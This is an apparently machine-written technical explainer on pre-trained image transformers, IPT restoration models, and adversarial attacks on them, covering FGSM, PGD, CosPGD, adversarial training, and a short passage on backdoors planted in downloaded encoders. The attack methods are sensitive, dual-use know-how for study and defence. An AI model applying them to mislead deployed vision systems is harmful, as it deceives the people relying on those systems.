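# Pre-trained image processing transformers and their use in adversarial settings

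## Image transformers, pre-training and adversarial images

A pre-trained image transformer is a neural network that divides an image into patches, relates the patches to one another through an operation called attention, and is trained on a large image collection before being adapted to a particular task. Some of these networks output images, for example to remove noise, rain or blur, or to raise the resolution. The first widely cited network of this kind was the Image Processing Transformer (IPT) of 2020. Most pre-trained image transformers instead output features, which are vectors of numbers that other software uses to classify images, search them or answer questions about them. Because pre-training costs far more than adaptation, a few organisations do it and publish the weights (the numbers set during training), and many others adapt the same weights.

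That sharing matters when someone has a reason to make a model fail. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify an image. Anyone who can download the network can compute such a change.

### How a vision transformer works

Transformers began as networks for text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied one to images with as few changes as possible. Later models have mostly kept this design, called the vision transformer (ViT).

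The network first cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224×224 image cut into 16×16 patches gives a 14×14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and one learned matrix turns these into a vector of fixed length $D$ (768 in the ViT-Base model size, 1,024 in ViT-Large). The vector that represents a patch inside the network is called a token.

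Attention by itself does not account for the order of the tokens, so shuffling them only shuffles the outputs in the same way. The network therefore adds to each token a learned vector representing its position. These vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout before training, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar position vectors and the vectors showed a row and column structure.

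A learned vector called the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch, is added to the sequence, bringing the example to 197 tokens. Each layer adds information from the other tokens to it, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image. Smaller patches give finer detail but slow the model down. With 8×8 patches, the same image makes 785 tokens, and Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, measured a drop from 312 to 63 images per second for ViT-Base.

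In each layer, learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. Stack these as the rows of three matrices $q$, $k$ and $v$, and self-attention is

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = A v .$$

Here $z$ is the sequence of tokens and $D_h$ is the length of a query or key. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in the new version of token $i$, and it is large when query $i$ and key $j$ point the same way. The softmax makes the weights in each row positive and scales them to sum to one, so every token becomes a weighted average of the values of all tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_h}$ keeps the products from growing with vector length. Each layer of ViT-Base runs 12 of these operations ("heads") in parallel, then passes each token separately through a small two-layer network, and adds each stage's input to its output.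 ViT-Base has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and ViT-Large has 24 layers and 307 million.

Convolutional networks, the older design, mix only neighbouring pixels in any one layer. A vision transformer can relate opposite corners of the image in its first layer, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found attention heads that did so. A tampered patch can therefore affect every token almost at once. Vision transformers also have less knowledge of images built in, so they have to learn more from data. When trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they scored a few percentage points lower than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 to 300 million training images, they matched or outperformed the convolutional networks. This is why practically nobody trains a large vision transformer from scratch for a single task.

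### Four ways to pre-train

The oldest pre-training method uses labeled images. The network predicts each image's class, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used ImageNet-21k (14 million images, 21,000 classes) and JFT, an in-house Google collection of 303 million images. ViT-Large reached 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet after pre-training on JFT and 85.30% after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. To move to a new task, the user replaces the "head", the final layers that output the classes, with a new head that has one output per new class.

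A network can learn to fill in missing patches without labels. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides a random 75% of an image's 196 patches. The encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, receives only the remaining 49. A much smaller decoder then takes the encoded patches, plus placeholder vectors for the gaps, and predicts the missing pixels. Training minimises the squared error on the hidden patches alone. The ratio is high because a network can fill a single gap by extending the neighbouring texture, without any representation of objects. *SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler design. It feeds the placeholders into the encoder, replaces the decoder with a single linear layer, and minimises the absolute pixel error on masked squares of 32×32 pixels.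 When He and colleagues tried placeholders in their own encoder, accuracy fell by 0.7 points if they then retrained the whole encoder, but by 14 points if they kept it fixed, presumably because real images contain no placeholders.

Self-distillation, the method of the DINO family, trains a network to agree with a slower copy of itself. In the original DINO, by Caron and colleagues, a "student" and a "teacher" of identical design receive different random crops of the same image, and training moves the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights $\theta_t$ are a moving average of the student's weights $\theta_s$:

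$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s ,$$

with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1. The student receives small crops as well as large ones and the teacher only large ones, so the student has to produce from a fragment what the teacher produces from most of the picture. There is a trivial solution, the same output for every image, and two operations on the teacher's output block it. Centring subtracts a running mean, which keeps any one dimension from dominating; sharpening exaggerates the differences between dimensions, which keeps the output from going flat. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled this line of work to 7 billion parameters and then trained smaller vision transformers to imitate the large one.

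*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. A batch of $N$ image-text pairs allows $N^2$ pairings, of which $N$ are real. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the real pairs and lowers it for the other $N^2 - N$. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion pairings. The finished model can classify images with no further training. The user encodes the class names as text and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. On ImageNet, this "zero-shot" method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the 1.28 million labelled examples. Some CLIP image encoders are also convolutional,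 but the widely reused ones are mostly vision transformers. Siméoni and colleagues report that two successors, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, each trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs.

### Fine-tuning, probing and frozen use

A backbone is a pre-trained encoder that serves as the base of a task-specific model. Full fine-tuning continues training on the new task and updates every weight. Linear probing keeps the encoder frozen, with its weights as published, and trains one linear layer on its features. Other frozen uses include nearest-neighbour search over stored features, CLIP's comparison of images with class names, and systems in which a detector or a language model takes the features as input.

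How much accuracy an encoder loses when frozen depends on its pre-training. A ViT-Large pre-trained with MAE scores 84.9% on ImageNet after full fine-tuning and 73.5% with a linear probe. A ViT-Small pre-trained with DINO scores 77.0% with a linear probe, although it has only 21 million parameters to ViT-Large's 307 million. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, describes this as a general pattern, in which methods that reconstruct pixels tend to produce features of a lower semantic level and usually need full fine-tuning to compete.

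Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate than linear probing on images unlike those in training. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on ten benchmarks whose test images differ from the training images, for example sketches in place of photographs. Fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on images like those in training, against 83% for linear probing, but only 59% on the shifted images, against 66%. They explained the drop with a simplified linear model with output $v^{\top}Bx$, where $B$ is the encoder and $v$ the head. The gradient changes $B$ only along directions that occur in the training images. Features in all other directions stay the same, while the head adjusts to the features that changed, so it no longer matches the unchanged ones. Training the head first and then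 fine-tuning everything largely avoids this problem. It beat plain fine-tuning by 10 points on shifted images and by 1 point on images like those in training.

This result shows that fine-tuning can damage what a model gained from pre-training, which is a concern when that gain is robustness. It is not evidence about attacks, because no attacker had altered any of those images. The choice between freezing and fine-tuning also matters to an attacker, because a frozen encoder is identical to the public file, while a fine-tuned one differs from it by an amount the attacker may not know.

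### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, chosen to make a model fail and usually too small to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found them in deep networks by posing an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ with $m$ values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ and a wrong class $l$, find the smallest change $r$ that produces the wrong answer:

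$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

The researchers fooled every network they studied on nearly every sample. Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet the networks still classified about half of them correctly, while crafted changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Those were small networks that predated the transformer, but Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, still describe transformers as potentially very brittle under small perturbations.

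In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used simple arithmetic to explain why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a network. Suppose part of the network computes a weighted sum $w^{\top}x$ over $n$ inputs. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ here is the average size of a weight. A 224×224 colour image has $n$ = 150,528 values, so these tiny changes add up to a large one, while random changes mostly cancel.

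To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make, in a stated norm. For a perturbation $\delta$ with entries $\delta_i$, the two usual norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| , \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} .$$

An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits how much each value can change, while an $\ell_2$ budget limits the total change, which the attacker can distribute among the values. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 and values from 0 to 1, the attacker could change a single colour value from 0 to 1, or shift all 150,528 values by about two thirds of one brightness level.

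Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four steps. A pixel with a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The same limit applies to green and blue, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible colours for that pixel, all of them hard to tell apart. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that attack code clips pixel values to keep them valid, so a red value of 254 can rise only to 255. If every value in a 224 × 224 colour image changes by the full four steps, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of about 6.1.

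A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without knowing the pixel scale. In a well-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues used $\varepsilon$ = 0.007, which was one step in pixel value because the network they attacked first converted pixels to a different range. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same number would be almost two steps of 1/255.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues spends the whole budget in one move:

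$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big) .$$

$L$ is the loss, which training minimizes, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $y$ is the correct label. Training computes how the loss changes with the weights. An attacker instead computes how it changes with each pixel, then shifts that pixel's value in whichever direction raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is fast but not optimal. Because the gradient is accurate only close to $x$, one big step can overshoot.

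Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big) .$$

$x^t$ is the attacked image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, normally well below $\varepsilon$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. If a step leaves the permitted region around the original image $x$, the projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ returns the nearest point inside. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each value. With $\varepsilon$ = 4/255 and $\alpha$ = 1/255, a positive gradient raises the red value of 120 by 1 at each step until it reaches 124, where it stays until the gradient changes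 sign. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the step usually follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation that has grown too long.

The update also works when $L$ is not a classification loss. $L$ can be the pixel error of the output when attacking an image restoration model, or the distance between the features before and after the attack when attacking an encoder alone.

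PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, but a higher one might exist elsewhere in the permitted region. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. This applies to networks whose gradients are informative, but a defence can make gradients useless without eliminating adversarial images. PGD then fails even though the network is still vulnerable. Evaluators therefore also use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and adaptive attacks designed for the particular defence.

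### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute the gradient in PGD, while a black-box attacker lacks this knowledge. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the usual black-box capability as query access, in which the attacker submits inputs and receives labels or confidence scores. An attacker can also avoid queries by running PGD on a surrogate model they hold and sending the result to the real target. This often works because adversarial images transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair share of theirs also fooled networks with other architectures or entirely separate training data.

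Calling a system black-box overstates its protection when its encoder is public. A company may keep its classification head and training data secret, but anyone can download the encoder, which is nearly all of the network.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did an early version, mixing clean images with FGSM ones, and cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the general problem as a minimum over a maximum:

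$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big] .$$

The attacker chooses the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the loss inside the brackets for image $x$ with label $y$. Training chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, PGD searches for the perturbation, and the network is then trained on the attacked images in the ordinary way. Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so training against a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as normal training, which is a serious obstacle for a large transformer.

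Researchers report both clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, and robust accuracy, measured on attacked images for a stated attack and budget. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box transfer attacks. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only classify clean images.

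Adversarial training provides evidence of robustness but does not prove it, because PGD finds a harmful perturbation that is not guaranteed to be the worst one. If training could solve the inner maximum exactly, a low loss would guarantee that no permitted perturbation succeeds. Proving that no perturbation within the budget changes a prediction requires a certificate, which relies on different mathematical methods.

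### Where an attacker can act

The input image is the obvious place to attack a system in which a restoration model cleans the image, a downloaded encoder turns it into features, and a small head makes the decision. Whoever supplies the image can add a perturbation, and PGD against the whole chain is the strongest simple way to compute one.

Attackers can target the shared encoder directly. An attacker with the public file can search for perturbations that move an image's features far from those of the original image, without knowing the task or what the head does. The same perturbation may then work against every product built on that encoder.

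Even if the restoration step is meant to remove perturbations, it is also a network with gradients that an attacker can use. The attacker can ruin its output, or choose an input that looks normal but that the classifier misclassifies after restoration.

Someone who controls the downloaded weights, or part of their training data, can plant a backdoor before the user gives the model any images. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern. NIST warns that organisations become more exposed to such attacks as they rely more on pre-trained models. The perturbation budget offers little help against backdoors, because a trigger can be a visible sticker far outside any $\varepsilon$, and a backdoored encoder can score well on both clean and robust accuracy.

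## How image processing transformers restore images and fail under attack

An image processing transformer takes in a damaged picture and outputs a repaired one. *Pre-Trained Image Processing Transformer* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced IPT, which uses one shared network to remove noise and rain and increase resolution. An attacker who disrupts the repair can mislead a classifier or person relying on the repaired picture.

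### From damaged pixels to tokens and back

IPT has a separate "head" for each task, located at the input rather than at the end of the encoder, where a classification head would be. In each head, a 3×3 convolution expands the three colour channels to 64. Two residual blocks follow, each of which applies two 5×5 convolutions and adds the block's input to its output. Height and width stay the same. After these five convolutions, each position in the 64-channel map combines information from a 19×19 square of input pixels, before any attention is applied.

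The network then cuts this map, rather than the image itself, into squares of $P \times P$ positions and flattens each square into a token. Several of the paper's authors worked at the technology company Huawei, and the code that Huawei (2021) released sets $P$ to 3 by default. IPT trains on crops of 48×48 pixels, so one crop gives

$$N = \left(\frac{48}{3}\right)^2 = 256 \text{ tokens}, \qquad P^2 C = 3 \times 3 \times 64 = 576 \text{ numbers per token.}$$

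The names in the code are easy to misread. Its "patch size" of 48 is the side of the crop, and its "patch dim" of 3 is the side of the square that becomes a token. If 48 were the token size, the whole crop would be a single token of 147,456 numbers, and attention would have no other tokens to relate it to.

A vision transformer for classification can use tokens of 16×16 pixels because it only outputs a label for the picture. IPT outputs every pixel, so it uses much smaller tokens, which makes attention computationally demanding. One attention matrix for a 48×48 crop has 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries, while one for a whole 480×480 photograph would have about 655 million. IPT therefore restores large pictures in crops that overlap by 10 pixels, then joins the results. This also limits the spread of tampering, because a changed pixel affects only the crops that contain it, normally four at most.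 However, an attacker who can alter the whole image can perturb every crop.

The 256 tokens, each with a learned position vector added, pass through 12 encoder layers. With LN for layer normalisation (which rescales each token), MSA for multi-head self-attention and FFN for a small two-layer network, layer $i$ computes

$$y'_i = \mathrm{MSA}\big(\mathrm{LN}(y_{i-1})\big) + y_{i-1}, \qquad y_i = \mathrm{FFN}\big(\mathrm{LN}(y'_i)\big) + y'_i .$$

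Twelve decoder layers come next. Their starting point $z_0$ is the encoder's output, and they receive one extra input, a learned task embedding $E_t$ that differs between, say, deraining and denoising. Writing the inputs for queries, keys and values in that order, a decoder layer computes

$$\begin{aligned} z'_i &= \mathrm{MSA}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z_{i-1}) + E_t,\; \mathrm{LN}(z_{i-1}) + E_t,\; \mathrm{LN}(z_{i-1})\big) + z_{i-1}, \\ z''_i &= \mathrm{MSA}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z'_i) + E_t,\; \mathrm{LN}(z_0),\; \mathrm{LN}(z_0)\big) + z'_i, \\ z_i &= \mathrm{FFN}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z''_i)\big) + z''_i . \end{aligned}$$

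The first attention step relates the decoder's tokens to one another, and the second takes information from the encoder's output. The task embedding enters the queries and some of the keys but never the values, so it affects which tokens draw on which others without adding anything directly to the content they pass along. Chen and colleagues found that the embedding for deraining emphasised the vertical direction, which fits the way rain falls. Without task embeddings, quality dropped by 0.1 to 0.5 decibels (defined below), depending on the task.

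Finally, the network reassembles the tokens into a 64-channel map, and a task-specific "tail" turns the map into an image. For denoising and deraining, the tail is a single 3×3 convolution from 64 channels to 3. For super-resolution, it also includes a "pixel shuffle", which rearranges groups of channels into a finer grid of pixels, once for ×2 or ×3 enlargement and twice for ×4. The whole model has 114 million parameters, somewhat more than ViT-Base.

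IPT's pre-trained layers accept only tokens of 576 numbers, which constrains anyone adapting the model. For deblurring, where useful information can lie far away, Chen and colleagues widened the view by switching to 256×256 crops and squares of 8×8 positions, and cut the channels from 64 to 9. This gives 1,024 tokens of 8 × 8 × 9 = 576 numbers, which the shared body can still process.

### Training on pictures damaged on purpose

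Training data is easier to make for restoration than for classification, because anyone can damage a good picture in a known way and use the original as the correct answer. The usual super-resolution dataset, DIV2K, has only 1,000 images, so Chen and colleagues cut more than 10 million crops from the million or so photographs in ImageNet, discarding the labels. They applied six kinds of damage to the crops: shrinking by a factor of 2, 3 or 4 with bicubic interpolation (a standard resizing method), adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 30 or 50 on the 0 to 255 scale of colour values, and adding artificial rain streaks.

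The main training loss is the absolute difference between the restored and the original picture, known as the L1 loss:

$$L_{\text{supervised}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N_t} \big\| \mathrm{IPT}(I^{\,i}_{\text{corrupted}}) - I_{\text{clean}} \big\|_1 ,$$

where $i$ runs over the $N_t = 6$ tasks. In practice each batch holds examples of one randomly chosen task, and training updates the shared body along with that task's head, tail and embedding.

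A second loss compares patches with each other. Let $f_a^{\,j}$ be the decoder's output for patch $a$ of image $j$, in a batch of $B$ images with $N$ patches each, and let $d$ be the cosine similarity. Then

$$l(f_a^{\,j}, f_b^{\,j}) = -\log \frac{\exp d(f_a^{\,j}, f_b^{\,j})}{\sum_{k \neq j} \exp d(f_a^{\,j}, f_b^{\,k})}, \qquad L_{\text{contrastive}} = \frac{1}{BN^2} \sum_{a,b,j} l(f_a^{\,j}, f_b^{\,j}) .$$

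The contrastive loss falls when patches of the same image have similar features and patches of different images have dissimilar ones. It resembles CLIP's loss, but pairs patches of one image instead of an image and its caption. The total loss is $L_{\text{IPT}} = \lambda L_{\text{contrastive}} + L_{\text{supervised}}$, where $L_{\text{supervised}}$ is the plain reconstruction loss. Chen and colleagues hoped that the contrastive term would help with kinds of damage absent from training, but the ablation they report is for ×2 super-resolution, which was in training. The best setting, $\lambda = 0.1$, improved the result by only 0.1 decibels, and $\lambda = 0.5$ was no better than leaving the term out.

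Pre-training ran for 300 passes over the data on 32 graphics processors. The user then keeps one head and one tail, discards the other heads and tails, and fine-tunes for 30 more passes on the chosen task. Training on all six tasks together gave about the same quality on those tasks as training on each alone, but results were about 0.3 decibels better on types of damage absent from the training data.

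### PSNR and the results

Researchers in this field report peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). For pixel values from 0 to 255 and a mean squared error MSE between the restored and the original picture,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}} .$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller error. Halving the squared error adds 3 dB, and cutting the typical error tenfold adds 20 dB. IPT's best-known result is 33.76 dB for ×2 super-resolution on Urban100, a benchmark of 100 city photographs, which corresponds to a typical error of 5.2 brightness levels out of 255. The best earlier model in the comparison reached 33.35 dB, or 5.5 levels.

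| Task and benchmark | IPT (dB) | Best rival in the comparison (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution ×2, Urban100 | 33.76 | 33.35 |
| Super-resolution ×4, Urban100 | 27.26 | 26.85 |
| Denoising, level 30, Urban100 | 32.00 | 31.69 |
| Denoising, level 50, Urban100 | 29.71 | 29.29 |
| Denoising, level 10 (not in pre-training), Urban100 | 36.99 | 36.69 |
| Denoising, level 70 (not in pre-training), Urban100 | 27.90 | 27.63 |
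| Deraining, Rain100L | 41.62 | 40.00 |
| Deblurring, GoPro | 32.58 | 32.44 |

Urban100 flatters the model a little. On B100, another standard set, IPT's lead at ×2 was 0.06 dB.

The denoising rows come from a revised version of the paper and are the better ones to cite for IPT. In the 2021 conference version, Chen and colleagues reported 33.75 dB for noise level 30 on Urban100, a lead of about 2 dB that the revision cut to 0.3 dB. A likely explanation is that Huawei's released evaluation code measures PSNR on brightness alone. The code's weights reduce an error that is equal in all three colour channels to 0.86 of its size, which adds 1.3 dB. Huawei's own run gave 33.82 dB, close to the original figure. If the rival models' scores were measured in full colour, the original comparison mixed two different measures. Comparing PSNR figures across papers therefore requires first checking whether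 each was measured on brightness or full colour.

The tests at noise levels 10 and 70 show that IPT can handle less noise or more noise than it was trained on. They don't show how it handles attacks, because Gaussian noise is random at any level.

Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of pre-training data. Convolutional networks restored images better than IPT when IPT was pre-trained on less than 60% of the data or none, but IPT overtook them with more. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found the same pattern in classification.

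### What pre-training changes inside the network

A gain in PSNR doesn't reveal what pre-training did to the features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Transformer-Based Image Pre-training for Low-Level Vision*, looked inside, using a smaller model of their own called EDT. It computes attention within local windows and has 11.5 million parameters, a tenth of IPT's number. To compare two layers, they ran $m$ inputs through the network and recorded, for each layer, an $m \times m$ matrix of similarities between its outputs for every pair of inputs. Call these matrices $K$ and $L$. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the two agree:

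$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L, L)}} ,$$

where HSIC is, up to a constant, the sum of the products of matching entries after centring. A value of 1 means that both layers arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and scale.

In super-resolution and deraining, the transformer layers formed two clear stages: earlier layers combined nearby information with some from far away, and later ones drew mainly on distant parts of the image. Pre-training made more of the layers around the boundary between these stages local. In denoising, the layers were nearly uniform and local throughout, and pre-training hardly changed them. Consistent with this, pre-training raised PSNR by up to 0.46 dB in super-resolution but only 0.02 to 0.11 dB in denoising. Li and colleagues suggest that the gain in denoising may also have been small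 because their denoising models already had a large training set.

Pre-training EDT on several related tasks improved its results more than pre-training it on more images for a single task. On Urban100 at ×2 enlargement, EDT scored 33.80 dB without pre-training and 34.05 dB after pre-training on 400,000 images for ×2 alone. It scored 34.27 dB after pre-training on 200,000 images across ×2, ×3 and ×4. EDT without pre-training also outperformed IPT at denoising, scoring 29.93 dB against IPT's 29.71 dB on Urban100 at noise level 50, which suggests that IPT's denoising results owe less to pre-training than they appeared to.

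This matters for security because denoising is the restoration task closest to removing an adversarial perturbation. If pre-training barely changes a denoiser's features, there is little reason to expect it to react to an attack differently from one trained from scratch. This is an inference from tests on ordinary noise, and confirming it would require testing both denoisers under attack.

### After IPT

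Later designs reduced the computation needed for restoration and then made it more general. IPT still needs fine-tuning for each task, and the user has to know which task applies. *QuReC* (2026) notes that single-task models often fail when the type or severity of damage varies, or when several kinds occur together. "All-in-one" restorers therefore handle many kinds of damage with one set of weights. Instruct-IPT does this by modulating the weights, according to the survey of the field in *ExplicitIR* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *RAM++* (2025) builds on masked image modelling, the idea behind MAE. The method in *From Physical Degradation Models to Task-Aware All-in-One Image Restoration* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) predicts an operator that reverses the damage and a map of the regions where the result is doubtful, then uses the map to guide a second pass.

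ExplicitIR predicts how strongly to change each location. Zhang and colleagues report that it averages 32.78 dB on a benchmark of haze, rain and three noise levels, without receiving the type of damage as an input. The best model in their comparison, which does receive it, reached 32.88 dB. ExplicitIR's design also mathematically limits how much each added block can change the features. This limit does not guarantee protection against attacks, because the network computes the strength of each change from the input picture, which the attacker controls.

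The word "robust" can also be misread in this literature. In *RAM++*, it refers to performance on extreme, mixed or unfamiliar damage, not on damage chosen to make the model fail.

### Attacking a network that has no label

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. A restoration network gives no label, so the attacker needs another measure of harm, and the obvious one is the error that training tried to reduce. Let $x$ be the clean original, $y$ the damaged picture and $G_\theta$ the restoration network. The attacker looks for

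$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(G_\theta(y + \delta),\, x\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon ,$$

usually with the mean squared error as $L$. PGD needs no other modification.

An attacker outside the laboratory rarely has the clean original image. The attacker can instead use the network's output for the unperturbed input as a reference, and PGD then pushes the new output as far from that reference as possible. The two outputs are identical at the start, so the error and its gradient are both zero, and the attack has to begin from a small random perturbation. A targeted attack avoids this problem by steering the output towards an image the attacker chooses. Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller introduced such attacks on deblurring networks in 2022.

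Image restoration has no class labels, so there is no natural threshold for a successful attack, and evaluators cannot report robust accuracy. They instead report the PSNR under attack for a stated budget and number of steps, and readers have to judge whether the resulting image would still serve its purpose.

Plain PGD may spend its effort badly on this kind of task. The squared error adds up over all pixels, and its gradient is largest where the output is already most wrong, so PGD can keep making ruined pixels worse while others stay intact. *CosPGD* (2023) describes an attack that shifts the effort. It multiplies each pixel's loss by a weight:

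$$L_{\cos} = \sum_{p} \mathrm{cossim}\big(\Psi(\hat{x}_p),\, \Psi(x_p)\big)\; L(\hat{x}_p, x_p) ,$$

where $\hat{x}_p$ and $x_p$ are the restored and true values of pixel $p$, $\Psi$ is the softmax function and cossim the cosine similarity. The weight is close to 1 where the output still matches the original and lower where it doesn't. *CosPGD* reports much stronger attacks than PGD on several tasks that make a prediction for every pixel.

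### Restormer, the Baseline network and NAFNet under attack

Earlier studies had attacked convolutional networks for super-resolution, deblurring, denoising and rain removal. Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023) tested transformers in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, because some classification studies had suggested that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks.

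They tested three related networks. Restormer is a U-shaped transformer that shrinks the feature maps and then enlarges them. Its self-attention relates channels, rather than patches, to one another, which avoids the huge matrices that force IPT to work in small crops. The Baseline network simplifies Restormer by replacing self-attention with "channel attention", a single learned weight for each channel. NAFNet (Nonlinear Activation Free Network) also removes the activation functions, the simple nonlinear operations between layers, and multiplies pairs of feature maps instead. Its designers had shown that these simplifications did not reduce quality on ordinary images.

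All three networks learned to sharpen blurred photographs from GoPro, a small dataset of 2,103 training and 1,111 test images. None had the large-scale pre-training that defines IPT, so the results concern restoration architectures and do not show whether pre-training would help or hurt.

The main attacks ran for 5, 10 or 20 steps, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 8/255 and a step size of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Four steps are enough to reach the edge of the budget, so the longer attacks improve the perturbation's pattern rather than increase its size. The table gives PSNR in dB under CosPGD. Rows marked "Adversarial" show networks whose training included attacked images.

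| Network | Training | No attack | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | Standard | 31.99 | 11.36 | 9.05 | 7.59 |
| Restormer | Adversarial | 30.25 | 24.49 | 23.48 | 21.58 |
| Baseline | Standard | 32.48 | 10.15 | 8.71 | 7.85 |
| Baseline | Adversarial | 30.37 | 15.47 | 13.75 | 12.25 |
| NAFNet | Standard | 32.87 | 8.67 | 6.68 | 5.81 |
| NAFNet | Adversarial | 29.91 | 17.33 | 14.68 | 12.30 |

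All three networks failed badly under attack when trained in the standard way. Restormer's typical error rose from 6 brightness levels to 69 after five attack steps and 106 after twenty, although no input value had changed by more than about 8. NAFNet, the best of the three on unaltered photographs, ended up the worst, averaging 5.81 dB after twenty steps. A plain mid-grey image would score at least 6.0 dB against any photograph, because no pixel value is further than half the range from mid-grey.

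The damage differed by network. Restormer and the Baseline network produced ringing, which is ripples alongside edges. NAFNet produced grid patterns and mixed up colours, and both grew worse with more steps. A person would see that something had gone wrong, but a classifier that receives the pictures automatically gets no such warning.

CosPGD made less difference here than its original paper suggests. Against Restormer with standard training, five steps of PGD gave 11.41 dB and five of CosPGD gave 11.36 dB. Against the Baseline network, the two gave identical results. CosPGD's weighting formula may explain this. If the softmax runs over a pixel's three colour values, which lie between 0 and 1, a pixel that flips from pure red to cyan keeps a weight of 0.67, and a grey pixel that becomes a different grey keeps a weight of 1. The weighting would then have little effect unless colours change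 drastically. NAFNet was the network whose colours changed drastically, and CosPGD was clearly stronger against it at five steps (8.67 dB against 10.27 dB for PGD), though the gap nearly closed by twenty steps. Ordinary PGD with enough steps appears to be an adequate first test for most restoration networks.

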